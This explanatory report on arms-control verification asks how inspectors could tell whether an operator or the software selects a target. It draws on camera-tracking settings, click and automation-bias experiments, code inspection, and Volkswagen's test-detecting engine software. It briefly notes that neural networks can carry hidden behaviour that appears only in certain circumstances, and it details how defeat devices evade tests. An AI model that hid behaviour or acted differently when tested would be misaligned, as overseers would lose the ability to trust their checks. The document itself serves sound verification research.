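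The single face therefore comes closer to the United Nations exclusion for a specific target that people have determined. The software must still establish that the person in view is the person in the photograph, a task Sari calls individuation. But unlike a filter set to "boat" or "person", the entry records whom somebody wanted to follow.

A location filter tied to the start of a track is better evidence of an automatic start than a class filter is. Frigate's *Camera Autotracking* documents an open-source program for home security cameras. Its automatic tracking requires a list of zones, and the camera starts to follow an object of the chosen type ("person" by default) when the object enters one of them. An operator who starts every track by clicking has no use for such a zone, so finding one is fair evidence that the program can start tracks automatically. An area that only hides part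 of the picture from the detector is much weaker evidence, because operators who click also benefit from fewer false boxes.

### The auto-lock flag

Of these settings, the auto-lock flag shows most directly whether an operator or the software starts a track. Canon's *Auto Tracking Application User Manual* describes one such setting, Auto Select, for cameras that film lectures and events. When it is on, the camera tracks a person who enters a chosen area, or anyone in view if the user has set no area. When it is off, the operator selects the person to follow. An inspector who finds Auto Select on can therefore conclude that the software may start a track.

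Flags in other products need more careful interpretation. Frigate's `enabled` flag is off by default, but "off" means that the camera doesn't follow anything, not that a person chooses the target. Panasonic's Auto Tracking Start checkbox sounds like Canon's setting but controls a later step. When the box is ticked, the camera starts to move as soon as the software has a target. When it is clear, the software can still pick a target, for instance by detecting a person in view, but the camera waits for somebody to press a start button. An inspector would be wrong to conclude from a clear box that a person chooses the target, because other settings control selection. For a weapon, the corresponding mistake would be to confuse selecting a target with engaging it.

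The two modes can also alternate within one session. While the camera is following someone Panasonic's software picked, the operator can switch targets by clicking on another person's box. A flag's value cannot classify such a session as one mode or the other, because the mode changes during it.

A flag shows how the program was set when the inspector looked at it. Frigate's users can switch automatic tracking on and off while the program is running by sending it a message. Its developers suggest enabling tracking only at night or when nobody is home, so an inspector who visits during the day could find it off. Panasonic lets users save tracking settings, including Auto Tracking Start, with a camera position, so recalling the position can change the flag without anyone opening the settings window. Canon's application holds up to five sets of tracking settings, and the set on the screen may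 not be the one used the day before.

Other rules can have the same effect as the auto-lock flag. Canon's Tracking Start Time timer sets how many seconds pass between detecting a person and tracking them. It is available only when Auto Select is on, so the two settings are consistent. Another program could use a timer while its flag is off. If the harbour program highlighted its top candidate and accepted it after three seconds without input, it could start tracking boat A while the officer was away, even with the flag set to disable automatic starts.

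Trackers also differ in what they do after losing an object. When Frigate loses its target, it searches the area where the target disappeared and follows an object of the same type if it finds one there. Bosch's cameras wait for the lost object to reappear, and they ignore new objects while following one. An older Bosch manual, reposted on ManualsOnline, describes the same behavior. A start flag would not show this difference, which determines whether the tracker keeps to the officer's original choice or switches to a passing tug.

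The table includes start areas and timers, because an inspector who looked only at the flag could miss them.

| Setting | Meaning under operator designation | Meaning under autonomous selection | Strength as a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Limits the boxes that the officer sees | Limits the detections that can become the top candidate | Very weak, even if the value is high |
| Threshold for new tracks | Limits the tracks that the officer can pick from | Limits the tracks that software can pick from | Very weak |
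| Class filter | Keeps irrelevant objects off the screen | Keeps software from following irrelevant objects | Very weak, unless it describes one individual |
| Area that starts a track | Has no obvious use | Marks where an object must be for a track to start | Fairly strong for an automatic option, weak for its use |
| Timer that accepts a candidate | Has no use if the officer must click | Starts the track when the time runs out | Strong for an automatic option, weak for its use |
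| Auto-lock flag, on | Contradicts a rule that a person must start every track | Lets software start a track | Strong for the setting on that day |
| Auto-lock flag, off | Is the expected value | Is possible if someone has changed it or another rule starts the track | Weak |

### Capability and use

An auto-lock flag is much better evidence that a program can select an object without a person than that it did so on a particular day. If the automatic option works, the program has that capability whether the flag is on or off. An inspector who finds a working option therefore has the main fact needed for a test based on capability, like the one the chair of the Geneva talks described.

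The operator's screen doesn't reliably show whether a camera has an Auto option. Bosch lets an administrator remove the tracking control from the operators' live-view page, so an operator may never have seen an Auto button on a camera that supports one. The icon may not identify the mode either. According to the manual on ManualsOnline, the same eye icon appears in Auto and Click, and its colour and blinking depend on whether the camera is searching, following or waiting.

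Turning on a flag also doesn't guarantee that the function works. Frigate can follow objects only with cameras that accept a particular kind of movement command. If a camera doesn't support it, Frigate logs an error and disables automatic tracking, even if the flag is still on in the settings file. Some cameras report support that they lack, and one model moves its zoom motor when it should turn. The inspector therefore has to see automatic tracking run on the actual equipment, as part of testing the whole program.

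A tracking application's licence can determine whether the operator is able to choose the target. Some Canon cameras come with a free version of the application in which Auto Select is permanently on and the start timer is fixed at zero, so the operator cannot choose a target by hand. The paid version offers both automatic and manual selection, and a user of the free version can unlock the full set of functions with a licence. For the free version, the application's name and licence status are better evidence of who picks the target than any threshold or class filter could be.

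These settings don't establish what happened on a given day. An officer may have clicked on every boat for a year in a program that has an automatic option, and a program set to manual today may have selected boats itself last night. To find out how the boats were selected, an inspector needs records of commands or other evidence that the program leaves when it runs.

An operator's presence doesn't distinguish the two modes either. Canon and Panasonic both advise customers to use automatic tracking where an operator can correct mistakes, so someone is normally watching in both modes. The auto-lock flag also doesn't show whether the operator can take over from the software immediately. Axis' *Digital autotracking API* gives manual steering precedence over automatic tracking, but a separate setting for the queue of camera commands can change that, so an operator may have to wait in one installation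 but not in another with the same flag.

### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much finding the auto-lock flag off should change an inspector's opinion. Suppose a rule requires a person to choose every object, and an inspector visits 200 systems, of which 100 comply and 100 do not. Before the inspector looks at any settings, the probability that a given system complies is 50 per cent.

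Assume that the flag is off in all 100 compliant systems. It is also off in 90 of the others, because their users switch it on only when they want it or because another rule starts the tracks. The inspector then finds 190 flags off, of which 100 belong to compliant systems:

P(compliant | flag off) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53

The probability has risen from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the inspector had been 80 per cent confident at the start, the same finding would raise that to only about 82 per cent. The finding is weak evidence because it is nearly as common among systems that break the rule as among systems that follow it.

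Finding the flag on would be far more informative, because under these assumptions it happens only in non-compliant systems. But it would happen on only 10 of the 200 visits. In practice it wouldn't be quite conclusive, since someone in a compliant office may have switched the flag on by mistake and never used it.

The result depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure. If visits were so unexpected that only 20 per cent of the non-compliant systems had the flag off, an "off" reading would raise the probability of compliance to 83 per cent. Repeated visits could also help. If each visit had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding the flag off on a non-compliant system, ten "off" readings on one system would bring the probability to about 74 per cent. The repeat readings would add almost nothing if the flag was off for the same reason every time, for example because visits always took place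 in office hours and the automatic mode ran at night.

### Reading the settings together

Inspectors rarely have to rely on one line of a file, and several settings that are weak evidence individually can be informative together. Suppose the harbour program's auto-lock flag is off, which suggests that the officer chooses the target, but someone has drawn a start area across the harbour mouth, set a three-second timer and limited the program to boats. Those three settings describe an automatic start, and it is hard to see why anybody would have prepared them for an officer who clicks.

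Settings that someone has adjusted are especially useful evidence. Canon lets users set up to four areas for Auto Select to ignore, for example because a poster on the wall looks like a person. Someone who had fitted these areas around the posters in a particular hall would have been preparing to use automatic selection there. Users can also draw the area where automatic selection applies, but only while Auto Select is on. A carefully placed area in a saved set of settings would therefore suggest that somebody had switched Auto Select on at least once, even if it is off now.

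A threshold of 0.25, an empty class filter and an auto-lock flag that is off may all be defaults that nobody has changed since installing the software. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent evidence would therefore make the case for operator designation look much stronger than it is.

A missing line can be just as hard to interpret. Frigate's *Full Reference Config* advises users to enter only values that differ from the defaults, and warns that the defaults may change in later versions. This helps the inspector, because every line in a file that follows the advice reflects somebody's decision. But if the line for automatic tracking is absent, the program uses the installed version's default, which is now "off". If a later version changed the default to "on", the same file would enable automatic tracking, so the inspector needs the version number and the documentation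 for that version.

Interface code and manuals can fill some of these gaps. Code that turns a click into a seed is good evidence that operator designation is possible. If there is also no path from the detector's list to the seed, the case for operator designation becomes strong, but an inspector has to examine the whole program to establish that. Manuals explain what a flag does, and the Panasonic checkbox shows why that explanation is needed. An operator who claims that the product has no automatic mode will also find it hard to explain away a manual that describes one. Keenfinity's *How to configure Intelligent Tracking for Bosch cameras with FW 8.47?*, a support page for a different firmware version, describes Bosch's two modes in almost the same words, so an inspector could expect to find both modes under either version. The older manual on ManualsOnline lists a third mode, triggered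 by alarms. A manual for the wrong version can therefore mislead, and no manual can show which mode an officer used.

A settings file occasionally contains evidence of use. Frigate can calibrate a camera by moving it through several positions and timing each movement. It writes the results into the settings file as `movement_weights` and keeps refining them as the camera moves during automatic tracking. The entry is empty before calibration, so numbers in it show that someone has prepared the camera to follow objects automatically, which the flag cannot show when it is off.

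An inspector could also copy the file on two visits and compare the numbers. If they had changed, then probably either someone had calibrated the camera again or it had been following objects automatically, even if the flag was off on both days. Unchanged numbers would be less informative, because the program may not have gathered enough new measurements to revise them. Frigate's automatic tracking starts when an object enters a zone, so if it had been used, software had started the track. The inspector could not tell from the numbers which object the camera followed or when.

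## Experiments on clicks, detector boxes and accepted suggestions

Settings rarely show how a program selected a particular boat, so an inspector might look at the saved starting box instead. If people and detectors start tracks in recognizably different places, or after different delays, the box could indicate which method the program used. Researchers have measured much of what the inspector would need to know, though usually for other purposes, such as ranking trackers or labelling photographs with less effort.

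### How trackers respond to an imperfect box

The usual test starts a tracker with a correct box in the first frame and measures how well its later boxes overlap the object. Wu, Lim and Yang (2013), in *Online Object Tracking*, pointed out that in practice a detector often starts the tracker and is likely to misjudge the object's position or size. They started each of 29 trackers from 12 slightly wrong boxes on each of 50 video sequences. Eight of the boxes were shifted by 10 per cent of the object's size, and the other four were 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.2 times the correct size.

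Boat A's correct box is 80 by 40 pixels. Shifting it sideways by 8 pixels leaves an overlap of 0.82 with the correct box, and enlarging it by a factor of 1.2 leaves 0.69. The officer's hand-drawn box has an overlap of 0.79, which is between the two, so a person drawing with a mouse could easily make errors of this size.

Average accuracy fell when the starting boxes were wrong. Wu and colleagues explain that a tracker given an imprecise box learns the object's appearance imprecisely and gradually drifts off the object. Boxes that were too large often did the most harm, because they included more background. But the effect varied considerably between trackers. TLD got worse as the box grew, while Struck did as well or better with a larger one. Another tracker, SCM, beat Struck by 2.6 per cent with correct boxes but trailed it by 1.9 per cent with the altered ones.

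Two years later, Wu, Lim and Yang, in *Object Tracking Benchmark*, repeated the test with 31 trackers and 100 sequences, which gave more than 700,000 results per tracker. Accuracy again fell on average. This time they attributed starting errors to detectors or to manual labelling. If the track drifts off boat A, a poor starting box may be the cause, but an inspector can't assume whether the officer or the detector supplied it. The researchers also knew the object's true position in every frame and could compare 12 starts on the same video, while an inspector normally has one track and no true positions to check it against.

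The trackers in these experiments date from 2002 to 2014, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to current software. The method was still in use in 2023, when *CiteTracker* applied the same shifts and changes of scale to a newer tracker. That paper also reports the worst result over different starting frames, where its tracker improves on OSTrack by 3.6 per cent. *RGBD Object Tracking* (2022), a review of trackers that use depth as well as colour, warns that trackers can be very sensitive to the starting box. It adds that people generally draw this box by hand, which introduces errors, and that researchers had long tested only with correct boxes.

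Models such as SAM 2 may preserve even less of the difference between two seeds. SAM 2 follows a mask, not the box itself, so a tight box and a slightly loose box around boat A could lead to the same track.

### How far clicks fall from the centre

In *Training object class detectors with click supervision*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) measured human clicks to find a cheaper way to train detectors. They showed photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to click on the centre of an imagined box fitting tightly around a named object. The researchers collected 14,612 clicks on 5,011 photographs averaging 300 by 500 pixels. The mean distance from the true centre was 19.5 pixels and the median was 13.1. Errors grew with the size of the object, but fell slightly when it filled the whole picture.

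Training reduced click error in a smaller trial on 400 photographs. People who had taken no test missed the centre by 43.8 pixels on average. A short qualifying test cut this to about 29 pixels, and hidden checks during the work cut it to 21.2. An inspector therefore can't take one figure as the normal human error. A harbour officer might not aim for the centre, since any point on the boat would do. Papadopoulos and colleagues also note that people tend to click on an object's centre of mass, which on a sailing boat with a tall mast may be well below the middle of the box.

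Suppose the harbour program simply placed an 80 by 40 box around the point where the officer clicked, and the click was 13 pixels above the centre of boat A. The seed would overlap the detector's box by only 0.51, and an inspector who had both boxes would see the difference at once. (Boat A is fairly small, so the typical error might be less than 13 pixels.)

If the click snaps to a detection, the tracker receives the same detector's box whether the officer clicks 1 pixel or 19 pixels above A's centre, because the box extends 20 pixels above it. Snapping therefore removes the difference in position whenever the officer and the software choose the same boat. The detector's box will have its own errors, perhaps cutting off the top of the mast, but both modes pass them on to the tracker.

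A seed that matches none of the detector's boxes is fairly good evidence that the program did not use its top candidate, although the seed may have come from other software, such as a motion detector, rather than from a person. An exact match is much weaker evidence of autonomous selection, because a click that snaps to a detector box also produces one every time.

If the program saves the original point as well as the final box, the inspector has more evidence of how the track began. Software that needs a point to represent a detection could use the centre of its box, whereas human clicks scatter. As a rough illustration, if click errors follow a bell curve in each direction and have the median of 13.1 pixels that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured, only about 1 click in 250 would land within one pixel of the centre. A dozen tracks that all began that close would be very hard to attribute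 to an officer. Scattered points would be consistent with human clicks but wouldn't prove that a person made them.

### How long a click takes

The people in this experiment took 1.87 seconds on average to click after the photograph appeared. The average ranged from 1.7 seconds for very small objects to 2.2 seconds for objects as large as the picture. Labelling a whole image without pointing at anything takes about 1.5 seconds, so Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that most of the time went into finding the object. For drawing a box, they cite a median of 25.5 seconds from an earlier project that needed accurate boxes, although an officer who wanted only a rough one would surely be quicker.

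At the harbour camera's 30 frames a second, 1.87 seconds is 56 frames. A detector that keeps up with the camera has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, so the program could start a track almost as soon as a boat passes the confidence threshold. Nobody can find and click on a boat within one frame, so if a boat comes out from behind a wall and its track begins on the next frame, software almost certainly started it.

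But the officer can usually see the boat before the detector reports it. A distant boat might score 0.45, just under the threshold, for a minute while the officer watches it approach. The officer could then click as soon as its box appears, and the track would start as quickly as an automatic one.

Slow starts are also ambiguous, because some commercial cameras can wait 1 to 5 seconds before they accept an object, and the average human delay falls within that range. A single track that starts two seconds after the boat appears could easily belong to either mode.

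A long series of starts might reveal more. A timer produces nearly the same delay each time, while a person takes longer when the harbour is crowded or the boat is hard to see. Twenty tracks that each began exactly 60 frames after the first detection would point to a timer. The amount of variation that would point to a person is less clear, because Papadopoulos and colleagues report average times but not the full spread.

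Their task was also easier than the officer's. They looked at still photographs, every one of which contained the named object. Each person saw 20 pictures in a row for the same kind of object, and could click on any example if a picture contained several. An officer who has to work out which of two moving boats lacks a permit will need more time to make the judgement that distinguishes operator designation from a reflex. Whether outside observers can use reaction speed to judge a drone in combat is an even harder question, because they seldom know when the operator first saw the target.

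### When a person accepts the program's suggestion

Even conclusive proof that the officer clicked would not show whether the officer compared the boats or simply accepted the one the program had highlighted. Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often people accept a machine's incorrect suggestions.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst,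 described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers estimated that people with the least background in AI switched after its advice 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

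Not all of this switching is automation bias, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing between two options would have produced 2.5, so following an adviser may have been sensible. People also switched when the adviser was human, and when the adviser was described as well tested, they switched most often for the human analyst.

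In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, who are likely to make such decisions professionally. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

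| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all counted rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all counted rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched members of the public. They also paid more attention to the adviser's reliability, switching almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested. Among the public, the description made almost no difference. The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the absolute switching rates, because Kahn and colleagues report the cadets' overall rate as 14 per cent in one place and 6.5 per cent in another.

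The last row of the table needs particular caution. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as distrust of algorithms and say that they counted rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, which would give about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may already have had the right answer.

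The finding about wrong advice is less vulnerable to this problem, because participants counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer. The cause of the difference is uncertain. The cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

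In both experiments, participants formed their own judgement before they saw the advice. But in the harbour, a program that highlights boat A shows its suggestion first, so the officer may never form an independent view. That could make people more dependent on the suggestion than they were in the aircraft task, but neither experiment tested this. Kahn and colleagues also note that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. In the harbour, this would happen if an officer overlooked the boat without a permit because the detector had not drawn a box around it.

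### Moving a cursor or saying "Go"

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) anticipated the problem of the highlighted candidate in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The American directive they examined required an operator to "select" the target and defined selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, which they thought left the practical meaning unclear. They asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target's image, or whether it is enough to say "Go" when there is only one potential target or group. They also asked whether selection could be as little as a conscious decision if the operator used a brain-computer interface.

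A clear advantage of a cursor is that an officer can click on one of eight boats on the screen to show which one is meant. The word "Go" works only if somebody or something else has already settled which boat it refers to. When there is only one boat, the two actions convey the same choice, except that the officer who moves a cursor has at least had to look at the right part of the screen.

Gubrud and Altmann propose that a treaty might require an unmistakable, affirmative act of selection whenever there is any ambiguity, for example because the system indicates several potential targets. The operator would then have to start the engagement with a further act. This could allow a bare "Go" when the system indicates a single target. But the number of indicated targets depends on the software. With the harbour program's threshold at 0.8, the screen would show A as the only candidate, but the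 ambiguity would remain because there are still two boats in the water.

A rule about hand movements also can't establish whether the person exercised judgement. In the aircraft experiments, everyone who switched to a wrong answer did so deliberately and within the rules of the task. Gubrud and Altmann appear to recognize this, because they add a second, much stricter condition that the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, target recognition or processing of raw data. An officer who clicks on a highlighted box only because its label reads "boat" would not meet this condition, despite following the rule about hand movements.

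One way to tell whether the officer or the software selected the boat is to ask what the officer would have done if the software had highlighted the wrong one. Suppose two officers each see 100 correct suggestions and 100 wrong ones (the numbers are invented). Both accept 97 of the correct suggestions, but the first accepts 15 of the wrong ones and the second accepts 92. Both click to accept, but only the first officer's judgement has much influence on which boat the camera follows. It is more accurate to say that the second officer confirmed the software's selections.

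This difference would be hard to see in ordinary operation. If the program's suggestions were right 95 per cent of the time, the first officer would accept about 93 per cent of them and the second about 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that an operator is approving whatever appears, since a careful operator with a good detector would have one too. An experiment has to include enough wrong suggestions to distinguish the two officers.

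### From the aircraft task to combat

Laboratory rates of automation bias can't be applied directly to weapons, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low. In the aircraft task, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. A weapon's software would presumably be right more often, which may make its operators less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. On the other hand, soldiers may know their equipment and its weaknesses far better than survey participants knew an imaginary adviser.

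The participants also worked alone, on still pictures, with no lives at stake and without exhaustion, enemy fire or a commander waiting for an answer. Cadets have not yet served as officers, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. They add that an army's procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who followed such a procedure would accept wrong suggestions without any personal bias, and a test of individual judgement would not reveal the cause.

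Real incidents include both overreliance on automation and mistaken rejection of it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. They also describe an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues discuss the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

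## Inspecting and testing the software before use

Even when an operator works carefully, the software may still be able to select an object with no operator present. The direct way to find out is to examine the program before use. Two of the people who have done the most to design a verification scheme for autonomous weapons doubt that this can work.

### The case against inspection

Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that verifying "the non-existence of an autonomous option in software is virtually impossible". They were considering a semi-autonomous weapon that can already find, track and rank targets and needs only a signal to engage. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch, and a remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software.

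Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that armed forces would consider an inspection of their control software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly load a modified version afterwards. Inspecting the outside of the weapon would not help, because the same vehicle can attack under remote control or under the control of its own computer. Altmann says a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points under the wings. But he thinks too many countries own armed drones for such a ban to be realistic.

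The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the American government until 2021, came to a similar view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, calling arms control of such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also opposed a global ban, and Altmann notes that governments have sometimes claimed that arms control can't be verified as a pretext for opposing it. The NSCAI doesn't fit that pattern very well, because it also urged the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop verification technology that would not reveal sensitive operational details.

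One of Altmann's reasons is about whether a government will grant access, and the other is about what happens after the inspectors leave. Neither implies that a competent reader with full access to the program would miss an automatic option in it. What inspectors could find with full access depends on whether they have the source code, the compiled program, the network's weights or only the working system.

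### Reading the source code

Suppose the harbour office hands over its complete source code, the text that its programmers wrote. Every track begins with a call to the tracker's start function. The inspector can search for each place that calls this function and work backwards to see what must happen before the call. For an imaginary version of the harbour program, the result might be:

| Part of the program that calls "start" | Seed it supplies | What must happen first | Does a person choose this boat? |
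|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse handler | Detection box under the cursor | A click | Yes |
| Re-detection | Top candidate after a loss | A click on some earlier boat | Not necessarily |
| Session recovery | Box saved before a restart | Whatever produced the saved box | It depends on the earlier start |
| Timer | Top candidate | Three seconds without input | No |

In this program, the detector's output can reach the tracker through the timer, without operator input. The re-detection routine is a less clear case because it needs an initial click but can then move the track to another boat.

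The inspector has to establish whether each route from the detector to the start function also requires an operator's action. Following the data isn't enough, because the detector's output can reach the tracker even if the operator makes every choice. When a click snaps to a detection, the tracker starts from the detector's own box.

In the code, an operator's action is an event, such as a mouse click at a certain position. If the program accepts these events over a network, it will process one from another program just as it would one from the operator's mouse. The inspection therefore has to cover everything that can send such an event. Otherwise, inspectors may correctly find that the tracker needs a click to start each track, but miss another program that can send the click without an operator.

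Laboratories that build arms control equipment have faced a similar task. *Tools for Authentication* (White, 2008), written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, defines software authentication as determining that a program performs only its intended purpose, and does so correctly and reliably over many years. Showing that a program does nothing else is harder than ordinary testing, which mostly checks that the intended functions work. White recommends that knowledgeable computer scientists read the code with the help of automated tools that highlight suspicious constructions.

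*Formal methods* can give more certainty than reading the code. They use mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property, such as never calling the start function without an operator's action. *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software & Firmware* (Peterson, 2024) describes a project to find formal tools suitable for arms control devices, whose code should do what it is supposed to do, "no more and no less". But the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, warn that these methods work best on software designed with proofs in mind. They are hard to apply to older code, and the mathematical model may leave out important details such as timing.

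The proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. An engineer might prove that the first track of each day starts with a click, but the program could still switch from boat to boat by itself for the rest of the day.

### What the theory of computation rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. There is also no general procedure for determining whether a program will ever reach a particular instruction, such as a call to the start function. These results might seem to support the word "impossible".

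These results concern a single method that would work for all possible programs, so a particular program may still be possible to analyze. For example, if the start function has only one caller, which runs only when a click arrives, a programmer can confirm this by reading a few pages of code.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. An inspector could in principle check every state the harbour computer can be in, but there are far too many, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The inspector has to rely on the program's structure, which may be clear or too tangled to follow.

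An analysis tool can be useful despite the limit if it may answer "cannot tell" as well as "yes" and "no". Suppose a treaty required software for which an agreed tool can prove that every start needs an operator's action. A "cannot tell" would then be a reason to send the program back, and the developer would have to simplify it. The general limits make it impossible to promise an answer about every program that an unwilling owner might present, but a treaty can still require that only analysable programs enter service.

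### Compiled programs and network weights

The harbour computer runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code the programmers wrote. Compiling usually removes function names and comments, so the start function may be identified only by its address in memory. An inspector can use a *disassembler*, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, and trace the calls as before. This takes longer, and some calls are hard to follow because the program computes their destinations while it runs. However, the inspector can examine what the computer will actually execute, including parts that other companies supplied without source code.

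The detector's weights, the numbers its network learned in training, are usually in a separate file. An inspector can often tell from the network's layout that it returns boxes and how many classes it distinguishes. Running the network on pictures of boats, buoys and gulls shows what it recognizes more reliably than the class names in the file do.

None of this shows who chooses the boat, because the same weights can be used whether an officer clicks on it or a rule takes the top candidate. Finding no detector at all would be more informative, but in promptable models such as SAM 3 the detector and tracker are parts of one network, so there may be no separate detector file to look for. Researchers have also shown that networks can contain hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, and no general method reliably rules it out.

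### Trials without an operator

An inspector can test the system without access to the code. In the harbour, the officer unplugs the mouse and boats pass in front of the camera. One run in which the program starts to follow boat A is enough to show that it has an automatic start, provided two conditions are met. Nobody must have been able to send a click from another computer, and the program must have picked out A rather than just giving a track number to every boat in view.

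A run in which nothing happens is much weaker evidence. Suppose 300 boats pass and the program follows none of them. If each boat had the same independent chance p of causing a start, the probability of seeing no start would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If each boat has a chance p of triggering an automatic start, the probability of seeing no starts in the trial falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The inspector could therefore be fairly confident that p is below 1 per cent, but only under the conditions of the trial. If a setting had turned the automatic option off, there would have been no starts however many boats passed.

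Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Twenty settings that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute each, they would take about two years of nonstop testing, even without varying the weather, the time of day or the kind of boat. The National Academies cite an earlier finding, about software in general, that testing doesn't exercise enough paths through a program to provide evidence that it is correct.

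Outsiders may also be able to detect an autonomous weapon while its developer is testing it. Gubrud and Altmann expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, and that such large programmes would be difficult to conceal. This is plausible for a swarm designed to attack major weapon systems, but less reassuring for a single camera and tracker. Most of the software is the same whether an operator's click or a detector starts the tracker, so the developer can test it openly with an operator.

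### How researchers found the diesel software

Passing a test may prove little about how software behaves in use, as car regulators learned. They test emissions with the car's wheels turning on rollers while the car stands still. The car follows a published speed profile so that independent laboratories can repeat the test. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading it. The engine software could recognize when it was being tested and used cleaner settings during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

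Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, looked for this mechanism in the engine controller's compiled software without official help. They got some copies of the software from car-tuning enthusiasts and others from a portal where Volkswagen supplies updates to repair shops. The enthusiasts also traded technical documents from Bosch, the controller's maker, including diagrams of what each function did and files that linked variable names to memory addresses. The researchers could not be completely certain that the documents were genuine, so they checked important parts against the machine code.

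They began by examining the documents by hand. One block tracked how far the car had travelled at each moment since the start of the drive and compared this with upper and lower limits, although its name, the "customer-specific acoustic condition", suggests engine noise. Several pairs of limits closely followed official test cycles. As long as the drive stayed within at least one pair, the software treated it as a possible test. Other parts of the engine software used the result to switch between two sets of values.

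The researchers then wrote a tool, CurveDiff, to search for the same pattern automatically. The controller's software used one standard function to read a value from a curve. CurveDiff found all the calls to this function and traced where their inputs came from and where their results went. It looked for two calls that used the same elapsed time but different curves, and whose results the program compared with the same distance. Such a pair checks whether the distance lies between two limits. The last step was to extract the curves and see whether a published test cycle fitted between them.

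The team ran CurveDiff on 963 versions of the software. Twenty exceeded the seven-minute time limit and 19 could not be processed, which left 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44 per cent, and the average analysis took less than two minutes. In 333 versions, at least one test profile was active. In the other 73, the carmaker's values made every profile impossible to match, so the mechanism was present but switched off. Software in the harbour can likewise contain code for an automatic start while the flag that enables it is off.

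CurveDiff also checked whether the acoustic condition altered the engine's exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides. The condition could do so in at least 268 versions, and the stored values confirmed that it did in 247.

The Fiat 500X used a different mechanism, which shows how much the tool depended on knowing what to search for. Contag and colleagues looked for Volkswagen's acoustic condition there and found no sign of it. But when they read the documents and the machine code, they found separate logic for "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". One part reduced catalyst cleaning 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test. They concluded that this amounted to a defeat device. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when they wrote.

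CurveDiff was not built to find a timer of this kind, and it examined each function of the program separately. The 518 versions without a match therefore lacked the pattern it could recognize, but they could still have contained defeat devices.

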